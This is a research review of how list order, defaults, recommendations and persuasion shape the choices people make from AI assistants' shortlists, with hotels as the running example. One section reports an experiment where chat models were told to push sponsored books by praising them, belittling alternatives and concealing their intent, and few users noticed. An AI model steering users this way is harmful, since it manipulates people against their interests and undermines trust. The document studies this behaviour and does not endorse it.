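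In general elections, being listed first had no detectable benefit for major-party candidates, though minor-party candidates did gain. In primaries, where all the candidates on a ballot belong to the same party, it added roughly one to three percentage points to a major-party candidate's vote share, and in nonpartisan races it added about three.

A party label gives voters a reason to choose a candidate regardless of order. When the ballot has no party labels, some voters seem to pick the first name they see. The traveller who has never heard of any of the five hotels is more like a voter in a nonpartisan race, although the traveller can also compare prices and descriptions.

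### The cascade model

A simple model shows how large a gap position alone can produce. In the *cascade model*, a reader starts at the top of a list, considers each item in turn and stops at the first acceptable one. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, give its formula. If *r* is the chance that a reader who reaches an item accepts it, the chance of choosing the third item is

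*r*₃ × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂)

because the reader must reject the first two items before accepting the third.

Suppose travellers read about three equally good hotels in order, accept each with probability 0.4, and stop when they accept one. The first hotel gets 40% of the travellers. The other 60% read about the second, and 40% of them accept it, which is 24% of the original group. That leaves 36% to read about the third, which gets 14.4%. The remaining 21.6% choose none. The first hotel gets nearly three times as many bookings as the third, although the hotels are equally good.

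In this model, the order changes which hotel people choose but not how many people choose one. Suppose one of the three hotels is better than the others, and travellers who reach it accept it with probability 0.6. That hotel gets 60% of the travellers in first place and 21.6% in third place. In both cases 14.4% book nothing, because they have to reject all three hotels whatever the order.

The cascade model fits real searches fairly well. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared several explanations for the clicks that followed. The cascade model explained clicks on the first few results better than the theory that some people click the top result indiscriminately, and better than the theory that attention simply fades further down the page.

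The cascade model is less accurate for options lower in the list, partly because it assumes that people never return to the list after a click. Guo and colleagues added a chance that they return and carry on. If half of those who click on a hotel come back, the three equally good hotels get clicks from 40%, 32% and 25.6% of travellers. Coming first is less of an advantage than in the cascade model because an early click doesn't always end the search.

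People also follow the order of a list less strictly than the model assumes. In the initial study by Joachims and colleagues, when students clicked the top result, they had already looked at the second 57% of the time. On Expedia, when people clicked on two or more hotels, the clicks were an average of 12 places apart. Ursu took this as evidence that people don't simply work down the page. They may scan the prices and star ratings and jump to whatever looks promising, which is easy in a table but harder in an assistant's paragraphs.

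### Why does the first option have an advantage?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people favour the first option, and they lead to different predictions about a short written answer.

*Reading takes effort*, so people may stop before they reach the later options. The Expedia results fit this explanation well, and so does the Cornell finding that students paid much less attention to results below about the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see. If effort were the only reason, order would matter little in an answer that gives five hotels one line each, but more if each hotel had a long paragraph or the traveller had to scroll through them on a phone.

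People may also take rank as a sign of quality. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", and it would explain why the Cornell students usually clicked the first result even though they looked at the top two about equally. If so, the first hotel should keep its advantage even when the traveller reads all five descriptions, particularly if two hotels seem equally good. The advantage should disappear if the assistant says that the order is random or alphabetical.

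Relying on rank can be sensible. Suppose an assistant lists five hotels, and the best one for the traveller is first 40% of the time and in each of the other places 15% of the time. A traveller who can't tell the hotels apart will find the best one 40% of the time by picking the first, compared with 20% by picking at random. If the assistant shuffled the list to avoid influencing anyone, the traveller would lose this information. But if a hotel has paid to be first, its rank no longer shows how well it suits the traveller, who may trust it anyway.

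Some evidence suggests that trust doesn't fully explain the bias. Keane and colleagues cite earlier work by O'Brien and Keane that found the same bias in plain lists of text that didn't look like a search engine. They think people may instead take the first result that is good enough, as in the cascade model. In line with this, O'Brien and Keane found that people were more likely to choose a highly relevant result when it came before many irrelevant ones than when it came after fairly relevant ones. The Expedia customers presumably also trusted the site to put good hotels at the top, but they were no more likely to book those hotels after looking at the details. Trust may matter most when people know little else about the options.

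Another possibility is that early items set the standard for later ones. A €120 hotel looks like a poor deal after a €90 one that is closer to the centre, at five minutes away, but attractive after a noisy one at €145. If so, order would matter even when the traveller reads everything and knows the order is random, but it wouldn't always favour the first hotel, since a weak first option can help the second.

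The Cornell experiment offers some support for this. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of the results, students clicked on less relevant results on average, even when the analysis counted only clicks on the upper half of the page. The same thing would happen if students simply took the first acceptable result, so the experiment doesn't prove that the early results changed anyone's standard.

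An experiment with a chat assistant could separate these explanations. Researchers could shuffle five hotels, tell half the participants that the order was random, and vary the length of the descriptions. If the first hotel lost its advantage only among people who knew about the shuffling, the other participants were treating rank as a signal. If its advantage grew with longer descriptions in both groups, effort would be the more likely cause. The researchers could also test whether early hotels set the standard by comparing ratings of the same second hotel after a strong first hotel and after a weak one.

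For now, results from search engines and travel sites are only a rough guide to shortlists of five. Pages on those sites are longer, so the results probably overstate the role of effort. Trust could matter more in a conversation, especially if the assistant has explained why it chose these hotels.

### Spoken lists

When an assistant reads a list aloud, the last option may have the advantage. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin set out the reasoning in a 1987 paper on the order of answers in surveys. Someone reading a list can stop to think about the first option, and may be tired or have already settled on an answer by the time they reach the later ones. A listener can't stop, because the second option interrupts any thinking about the first. When the list ends, the last option is the easiest to remember, and the listener has time to consider it.

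A driver who hears five hotel names and prices may therefore remember the last one best, while the same driver would favour the first on a screen. But if the assistant stops after each hotel to ask whether the driver wants to book it, the driver can accept an early one without hearing the rest, as in the cascade model. The first hotel should then regain its advantage. Two or three options, with a short summary at the end, would be easier to remember than five.

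The order of a list may have a different effect in speech than in text. Putting the best option first helps a reader who stops early, but a listener who hears the whole list may need the assistant to repeat that option at the end.

### Searching too far down a ranked list

If a list runs from best to worst, looking further down can lead to a worse choice. In *When Two Rights Make a Wrong* (2005), Kristin Diehl found that easier searching and a stronger wish to choose accurately, which would normally help people choose well, could both lower the quality of their choices from ordered lists. Both led people to consider more of the mediocre options further down, and looking at more options also made people less selective about which ones to focus on.

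If an assistant lists the best option first, comparing all the options can lead to a worse choice than taking the first one. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one hotel is worth 80 points to a traveller and four others are worth 60 each. From the descriptions, the traveller judges each hotel correctly 90% of the time and overrates it by 30 points the other 10%. A traveller who books the first hotel without reading further gets 80 points. One who reads about all five and books whichever seems best will book a weaker hotel about 31% of the time, and will get about 74 points on average.

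If the assistant lists the same hotels in random order, a traveller who books the first one gets 64 points on average, while one who reads about all five still gets about 74. Searching further therefore improves the result when the list is random but worsens it when the list is ranked, even though the hotels and the traveller's mistakes are the same.

The amount of searching can also affect how people feel about a list. Diehl and Zauberman (2005) note in *Searching Ordered Sets* that a list should be more satisfying to search from best to worst than from worst to best, but they found that this depends on how much people search. Someone who stops after two hotels has seen only the best of a ranked list, while someone who reads to the end has seen the options get steadily worse and finishes on the weakest.

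Malthouse and colleagues cite Diehl's work for the related finding that ordering options concentrates people's attention near the top. This is useful if the assistant knows what the traveller wants. But after an eight-word request, the assistant may have ranked the hotels by price and location for a traveller who cares most about sleeping with the window open. The fourth hotel could easily be the best for that traveller, and reading past the first few would then be worth the effort.

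## What happens when one option is preselected or recommended?

An assistant can recommend a hotel or make it the default, and either singles the hotel out more openly than listing it first. The traveller must still choose a recommended hotel, while a default takes effect unless the traveller objects.

Most experiments on singling out an option have studied defaults, but a chat assistant that can't book anything can only recommend. How well the findings apply to recommendations depends on why people keep defaults.

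### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three causes of default effects: ease, endorsement and endowment. The three come from a 2011 paper by Dinner and colleagues.

*Ease* is the effort a default saves. People can keep the default without doing anything, and they can check whether it is good enough instead of comparing all the options. In a chat, choosing the default no longer saves action, since "book the second one" takes as much typing as "book the fourth one", but it still saves thought. A traveller who confirms that the assistant's pick is quiet and costs less than €150 can skip the other four descriptions.

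*Endorsement* is the advice people read into a default. If a booking form arrives with the breakfast box ticked, the traveller may assume that most guests want breakfast. They may also suspect that the hotel makes good money on it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. Endorsement should carry over to a chat better than the other causes, because an assistant states its advice outright, rather than hinting at it with a ticked box, and can give reasons.

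*Endowment* is the feeling that the preset option is already one's own. People then judge the alternatives by what they would lose, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A traveller who feels settled in a quiet hotel thinks more about the sleep they would lose at a livelier one than about the rooftop bar they would gain. A hotel recommended in a list of five isn't yet the traveller's, so endowment should be weak in an ordinary chat. It could be stronger if the assistant holds a room, or plans three days of walks starting from the hotel, before the traveller has agreed to stay there.

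The effect of a default also depends on time pressure. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues ran four experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. A traveller who is about to board may therefore be more likely to accept an assistant's preselected option than one with a free evening.

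### How strong are default effects?

The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each experiment compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The average effect size was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

In the 38 results from yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of travellers would tick a box to add breakfast, an average default effect would mean that about 67% get breakfast when the box is already ticked.

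Forty-six experiments clearly showed that people chose an option more often when it was the default, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people chose it less often. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Effects were larger for purchases of products and services, which would include hotels, and probably smaller for environmental decisions.

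The 27 points are the gap between presetting "yes" and presetting "no". The meta-analysis left out comparisons with a forced choice, so it can't tell us how far either preset moves people from what they would choose if they simply had to answer. For example, if 55% of travellers would take breakfast when the form made them answer yes or no, the ticked box would add 12 points and the empty box would subtract 15. A chat shortlist is closer to a form that requires an answer than to one with a preset answer.

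Two trained coders rated how strongly each experiment's design was likely to trigger each of the three causes. Effects were larger in experiments rated higher on endorsement or endowment. Each extra point on those scales was associated with an increase of about 0.3 in the effect size. Ease made no detectable difference.

Effort may still matter. Few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out, the coders were inferring people's reasons from the design of a form, and most of the variation remained unexplained after the analysis took their ratings into account. Real institutions do vary how hard it is to opt out. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, then began to require a notarised statement. In another meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), changes to the effort a choice required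 had the largest average effect of six kinds of intervention, at 0.52.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are a type of *nudge*, a technique that changes how a choice is presented without banning any option or significantly changing its cost. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general, and some of their doubts apply to defaults.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 450 results from over 200 studies. The average effect size was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and 0.62 for defaults alone. They also expected about 15% of nudges to backfire. Effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, a typical sign of publication bias. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if only significant results are published, the published small studies will overstate the effect.

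In the first version of the paper, Mertens and colleagues tested how much this could matter. The average effect fell to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.03 if it was severe. They thought their data only partly supported the severe case.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, that the bias was severe. When they combined several correction methods, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They found strong evidence that nudges that give people information have no effect on average.

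Mertens and colleagues group defaults with changes to the effort a choice requires and to the range of options, and call this group decision structure. The corrected average effect for the group was 0.12, and the data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect. They didn't report a separate figure for defaults.

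Some critics object to the average itself. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that an average across such different interventions means little, with or without a correction for publication bias. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) developed the point by examining what the corrections assume. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The correction methods assume that the true effects follow a bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the same data would appear if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any negative results were missing, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

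Replication Index calculates that, even in the sceptics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect between 0.26 and 0.44. This is evidence against the claim that nudges never have an effect. It is less useful for designing an assistant, because any set of effects has a positive average once the negative ones are excluded. The designer would need to know beforehand which nudges will work.

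Government trials avoid much of this problem, because the results are on file whether or not they were impressive. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. Across 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

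The government trials were far larger, with a median of about 10,000 people receiving each nudge, compared with 484 in the journal trials. They also relied more on letters and emails and less on personal contact. The published version of *RCTs to scale* attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

However, DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults from their main analysis. The units had tried only two, both in one trial, because agencies are seldom free to change a default. DellaVigna and Linos note that defaults tend to have larger effects than the reminders and simplified letters they did study. The 1.4-point figure therefore doesn't estimate the effect of defaults, though it is a reason for caution about published nudge experiments in general.

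Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their data for publication bias. Oddly, eight studies with large effects appeared to be missing, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to publish another demonstration of a strong effect, but warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Defaults probably do have an effect on average, but its size is less certain than the confidence interval around 0.68 suggests.

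### Choice screens on phones

Regulators have tested the power of defaults on a much larger scale by requiring phones to show a *choice screen*, a page that asks people which search engine or browser they want. If people used the preset program only because it was preset, many should switch once they have to choose.

*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) studies three attempts to weaken Google's position as the preset search engine on Android phones. It compares changes in search engines' market shares in the affected countries with changes elsewhere over the same period.

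In the European Economic Area, new Android phones began showing a search engine choice screen during set-up in 2020. At first, Google's rivals had to bid for a place on it in quarterly auctions in each country. Later, as Decarolis and colleagues describe, places became free and went to the five most popular engines. Google's share of mobile searches fell by less than two percentage points. It was 97.38% just before the launch and 97.16% in January 2021, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s search choice screen had virtually no effect on search market share*.

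One reason is that people with older phones never saw the screen. But Decarolis and colleagues estimate that Google would have lost only about three points even if every Android phone had shown the screen. Most people apparently wanted Google, or at least recognised its name and saw no reason to try another search engine.

In Russia, Google's share fell by about seven points. The choice screen there reached people who already owned an Android phone, because it appeared when they opened an updated version of Chrome. Yandex, a Russian search company, says the screen offered three search engines: Yandex, Google and Mail.ru. Yandex was already a strong competitor, so people who turned away from Google had a familiar alternative.

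The largest fall, about 12 points, came in Turkey, which didn't use a choice screen. Its competition authority instead made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate to preset a different search engine. This fits the breakfast example, where moving the tick to the other box has a larger effect than asking an open question. The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

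Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that people have misread the Android study as proof that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. The objection seems fair, since that share fell by less than two points in the EEA.

The evidence on choice screens is more encouraging for browsers. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required iPhones and Android phones to show a screen where people choose their browser. 9to5Mac reports that the list on iPhones must be in random order so that Apple's Safari doesn't get a favourable place. An earlier experiment, described in Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), found that the order of browsers on such a screen affects which one people choose.

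*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of daily users of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the EU's choice-screen rule took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

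iPhones showed the browser choice screen to existing owners when they opened Safari, and a later version removed the "Not Now" button and put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Android mostly showed the choice screen on new phones and usually left Chrome's icon where it was. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among the Android users who saw a choice screen.

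The effect also grew over time. On iPhones, the estimated increase was about 12% in the first month, 59% in the tenth and 98% in the thirteenth, so an evaluation after a few weeks would have missed most of it.

The doubling for Firefox and the fall of under two points for Google are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose 90 people in a hundred use the preset browser and two use a small rival. If two people switch from the preset browser to the rival, the rival grows by 100% and the preset browser loses two percentage points. The Firefox study can't show how much the leading browsers lost because it had data only for Firefox. Mozilla, which has an interest in the result, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

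Phone users mostly know the leading search engines on a choice screen, and many have used one of them for years. The traveller has no habit or familiar brand to return to among the forty hotels, so may be easier to steer than someone choosing a search engine.

### When the assistant argues for an option

A choice screen only lists options, while an assistant also describes them and can argue for any of them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much arguing for an option, beyond listing it, affects what people choose.

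The researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

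The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and someone who ignored all promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

On the search page, each screen of ten results began with two sponsored books. In the chat, each request produced five books in a carousel, a row that people swipe through one at a time, with the sponsored book first. One group of chat users saw neutral descriptions. For the other three groups, the model was instructed to persuade people to take the sponsored book. The first of these groups had no further conditions, the second got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label, and in the third the model hid its intent.

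| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement on the search page had no clear effect, since 22.4% is within the range expected by chance. The neutral chat result was above chance but not reliably different from the search page result. Persuasion raised the figure by 34 points without changing the sponsored book's place in the carousel. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

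The rate was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ranges from no fall to a fall of about 12 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. The comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the people who saw the label took part in the second experiment, a few weeks after those who didn't. Still, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book after the researchers told them that the chatbot would promote some books.

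This matches other research on nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review article, reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't change how susceptible they are to it, but whether they already wanted the option does. In the book experiment, all five suggestions matched what the participant had asked for, so the model seldom steered people toward something they didn't want.

### Did people notice, and did they mind?

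After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. When the model persuaded openly, only 22.3% reported any bias. On average, 80.1% of the books those participants named were actually sponsored.

Even when the label was shown, the average score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues think people may have read the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to how the chatbot was talking. Some may also have noticed the promotion but not considered it bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

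A model that hid its intent was less persuasive but harder to detect. Even so, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

To measure how much people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar in its place. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and none of the differences were significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction, because people who had been persuaded to choose a book were no more likely to give it up than the others.

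Participants in any group can't have been very convinced of their choices, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost seven dollars. The result still suggests that the steered participants were no less pleased with their books than the others were, which is plausible when the model promotes one of five books that all fit the request.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of participants keeping the book hardly changed in the search group. It fell by 3.2 percentage points in the neutral chat group and by about five in each persuasion group, including the one that had seen the labels all along. Only about a third of participants had first kept the book, so a five-point drop was a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. Some people evidently minded the sponsorship, but whether such steering counts as manipulation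 is a question about autonomy.

### Position compared with wording

The cleanest comparison is between the two chat groups without labels or concealment, which differed only in what the model said. In this experiment, being first in the carousel raised the sponsored book's share from an expected 20% to 26.8%. The model's arguments raised it further, to 61.2%, an increase about five times as large as the one from position.

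A small effect of position is consistent with the results from Expedia, where rank affected which hotels people looked at but not which ones they booked after looking. Participants could see the next book in the carousel with one swipe, so most of them probably looked at all five. They might not look at every option in a long written answer.

In the transcripts, the persuasive models used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book and for hardly any of the others. They also tied sponsored books to the participant's stated tastes far more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They rarely made outright false claims.

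The models also played down the other books, either by adding caveats or by describing them in a bland line that gave no reason for interest. These two tactics predicted the participant's choice better than any form of praise. The link may not be causal, because the study didn't control when the models used each tactic. For example, the models may have replied differently to participants who already liked the sponsored book.

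If making the alternatives look worse does sway people, that would help explain why the label had so little effect. A traveller who sees "Sponsored" beside a hotel can discount the praise for it. But the other four hotels still have only one dull sentence each, and the label doesn't supply what the assistant left out about them.

These figures don't measure the effect of an ordinary recommendation. The models were instructed to sell a randomly selected book, whereas an honest assistant picks the hotel that seems to suit the traveller and may describe the others fairly. No group in the experiment saw a plain "I'd go for the second one" beside five even-handed descriptions, so the effect of the recommendation alone is unknown. An honest pick could be more persuasive, because it would fit the person better. Salvi and colleagues make the same point about advertisers who match products to people.

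The stakes were also low. Participants chose one cheap book in a single session of about 11 minutes, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up elsewhere. A traveller about to spend €450 on three nights has good reason to check a review site, and may learn there that the hotel with the flat description is the quiet one.

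## What do today's assistants show, and what decides the order?

The chatbots in the book experiment promoted sponsored titles because researchers had instructed them to. Outsiders can't see the instructions behind an ordinary shopping answer, so to learn what assistants usually do, researchers ask them real questions several times each and compare the answers.

### The same question, asked three times

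The audit *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* used 117 questions that people had asked chatbots when seeking advice on a physical product. It excluded questions that named a product, gave a price in figures or asked for a set number of suggestions, so the assistant had to decide how many products to show. In September 2026, the researchers put each question three times to ChatGPT, to Google's chatbot Gemini and to Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary (an AI Overview) above its results. They sent the questions from the Netherlands without logging in to the chatbots, which therefore knew very little about the person asking.

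The table covers the 700 answers that named at least one product or brand. AI Overviews contributed the fewest answers, because the researchers could recover an overview from only 134 of 351 searches.

| What the answer did | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best, overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
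| Grouped products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

When asked which phone has the best camera, Google's AI Overview called one phone "widely rated as the best overall camera phone", while ChatGPT introduced a different one with "my pick right now is". ChatGPT usually recommends an option. Google's two services rarely state a preference of their own, although they call some product the best in nearly half of their answers.

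All three usually asked the user a question, such as how much they wanted to spend. But the table includes only answers that named products, so the question came with the shortlist instead of before it. A traveller, for example, would see some hotels before the assistant asked about noise.

The researchers compared the three answers to each question and found that the assistants seldom switched between naming a product and naming none, doing so for 11% to 13% of questions. The assistants called a product the best in some answers but not others for 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant. ChatGPT was inconsistent about stating a first-person preference for 21% of questions, Gemini for 15% and AI Overviews for 5%.

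If every ChatGPT answer had a 79% chance of stating a preference, whatever the question, the three answers would differ on whether to state one for about half of the questions (3 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.50). They differed for only 21%, which suggests that the wording depends largely on what people ask and partly on chance.

The products changed much more. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number of different products across the two. If two answers list five hotels each and have two in common, they contain eight different hotels, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The average overlap between repeated answers was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If every answer had listed five products, two ChatGPT answers would typically have shared one or two, and two AI Overviews three.

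The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overview. Two travellers who send ChatGPT the same request could therefore see mostly different hotels without knowing it.

The researchers recorded the products in order of appearance, but the paper doesn't report how many an answer typically names or how often the lists were ranked. An AI model labelled the answers, but its labels for whether a list was unranked hardly agreed with those of human readers (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement), possibly because chat answers often don't make clear whether their order means anything. People may still treat the first option as the best.

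Some of the variation probably comes from assistants using different web pages. On average, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of the websites they displayed as sources for the same question, and in 77% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT most often displayed the review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while AI Overviews most often displayed Reddit and YouTube.

The researchers could see more of how the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to software developers worked. Its searches returned an average of 37 pages per question, and its answers cited about three of them, but the researchers couldn't tell which pages had influenced the recommendations. The order in which a model reads the pages may also affect the recommendations.

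### Which brands get left out?

Malthouse and colleagues studied the omissions more closely by asking six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. The requests gave no details about the buyer. Each model answered each request 40 times, which made 240 lists per category.

They used two measures. *Brand recommendation probability* is the share of lists that include a brand. *Mean reciprocal rank* also accounts for position. It is the average of a brand's scores across the lists, where first place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, and a missing brand scores 0.

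Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel four times. The Adler comes first in two answers and third in one, and is missing from the fourth. Its recommendation probability is 75%, and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0) / 4, or 0.58. The Zentral comes fifth every time, so its recommendation probability is 100% but its mean reciprocal rank is only 0.20. If travellers rarely read past the second hotel, the Adler will get more attention even though the Zentral appears more often.

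The models were very consistent in some categories. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of drills, and DeWalt consistently ranked highest. Each list had room for only five brands, so no other brand appeared, including Craftsman and Black+Decker. The models also never named L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op for hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips for coffee makers, although all are large, established brands.

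This consistency seems at odds with the audit, where the products ChatGPT recommended changed from one answer to the next. One explanation is that the brand can stay the same while the product changes, as it would if two answers recommended different DeWalt drills. Malthouse and colleagues also switched off web search, which removed one source of variation, and used the developer versions of the models. In the audit, the developer and consumer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the websites they displayed for the same question. The brand study is therefore better evidence of which brands the models name without web search than of what shoppers see.

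Fame explained little about which brands the models favoured. A market research firm's measure of how readily brands come to mind puts Disney's cruise line far ahead of Viking's, but the models almost never named Disney and featured Viking prominently. For drills and jackets, they tended to favour expensive brands. Across all five categories, the best predictor of a high mean reciprocal rank was how often people searched for the brand on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added little predictive power once the analysis included the other measures.

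These are correlations, and Malthouse and colleagues make no claim about causes. But if hotels follow the same pattern, a small, quiet hotel that few people look up would struggle to get onto a shortlist a model produced without searching, however well the hotel suited the traveller.

### Stating needs changes the list

Malthouse and colleagues tested whether details about the buyer would make missing brands appear. They chose Craftsman and L.L.Bean, which had both scored zero, and wrote 20 requests for drills and 20 for jackets without naming either brand. One drill request described a buyer who watches YouTube tutorials and spends weekends building things, but isn't a professional contractor. One jacket request described a teacher who wanted something tough and affordable for school field trips.

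Craftsman, which aims at this kind of home user, rose from 0% to 35.4% of the lists. L.L.Bean rose from 0% to only 5.4%, even though it sells the kind of practical outdoor clothing the teacher described. Craftsman's mean reciprocal rank was 0.108. Dividing that by the share of lists that included it gives about 0.31, so when Craftsman appeared, it was usually around third.

The models did have information about both brands. When Malthouse and colleagues wrote requests in language from the companies' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. Real shoppers wouldn't write like that, but the result shows that a model can omit an option it would usually recommend if the request were worded differently.

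Both brands had started at zero, so any change had to be an increase, and two brands are too few to show how much a detailed request usually helps. The study still supports giving a model more detail. A traveller could write "I wake up at the slightest noise and don't mind a 20-minute walk" instead of "quiet hotel near the centre". Asking for "a small family-run place" may also bring up suitable hotels that the first request missed.

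### What OpenAI says about selection and order

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the factors ChatGPT uses to select products. It uses the request and the information it has about the user, including saved memories and custom instructions. It also uses prices, product descriptions and other material from third parties, answers the model generates before it processes any new search results, and OpenAI's safety and product policies. The importance of each factor varies. If someone gives a budget of $30, for example, ChatGPT gives more weight to price.

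The habits that Malthouse and colleagues measured can affect a live recommendation through the answers the model generates before it searches. If those answers include DeWalt, DeWalt may have an advantage over a brand that appears only later.

On this page, OpenAI gives ranking rules only for merchants and doesn't explain how many products ChatGPT shows or what decides their order. When someone selects a product, ChatGPT can list the shops that sell it, ranked by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the product's maker or main seller. For our traveller, this would be the order of the booking sites that offer a chosen hotel, which matters much less than the order of the hotels.

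The ranking of merchants can still affect the choice between products. The price in ChatGPT's first answer typically comes from the first merchant on the list, which may not be the cheapest. If the first merchant for one product charges €20 more than other merchants charge for it, that product will look worse on the shortlist than it should.

ChatGPT also writes labels such as "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular" that can appear on product images. OpenAI warns that these are not verified and "Budget-friendly" might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. A label like this can work as a recommendation because it gives a hurried reader a reason to stop at that product.

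OpenAI says that its product results are not ads and that ads appear separately. In the book experiment, by contrast, the sponsored book was one of the five results, and the model generated arguments for it. Keeping ads separate matters more as they spread. OpenAI extended ads to 31 European markets in August 2026, and *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* cites research that found ads in 10% to 14% of ChatGPT sessions with product questions.

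An earlier version of OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* also stated that ChatGPT selects results independently and that OpenAI's partnerships don't influence them. The newer version leaves this out, so it no longer rules out that partnerships affect the results, but the omission doesn't show that they do.

OpenAI also offers a slower tool for more complicated purchases, described in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). The tool first asks about things like the budget, who the product is for and which features matter. It then shows products while it is still searching, and the user can mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this". After a few minutes it produces a buyer's guide with the top products and the trade-offs between them.

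Buttons like these suit people who recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. A traveller who rejects three hotels on busy streets gives the assistant a clue that they dislike noise, without having to say so. If all three hotels were also expensive, though, the assistant could wrongly take price to be the reason.

OpenAI evaluated the tool by measuring the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. This catches clear mistakes, like a €200 hotel when the traveller's limit is €150. But all forty hotels in our example fit the request, so any five of them, in any order, would score 100%.

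### What people do after reading the answer

Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people from an assistant's answer to an online shop in *Straight to the Product*. They used data from volunteers who agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The main analysis ran from July to October 2026 and covered 20 large retailers. It focused on people who had not visited the shop in the previous week and had not mentioned it before the assistant did.

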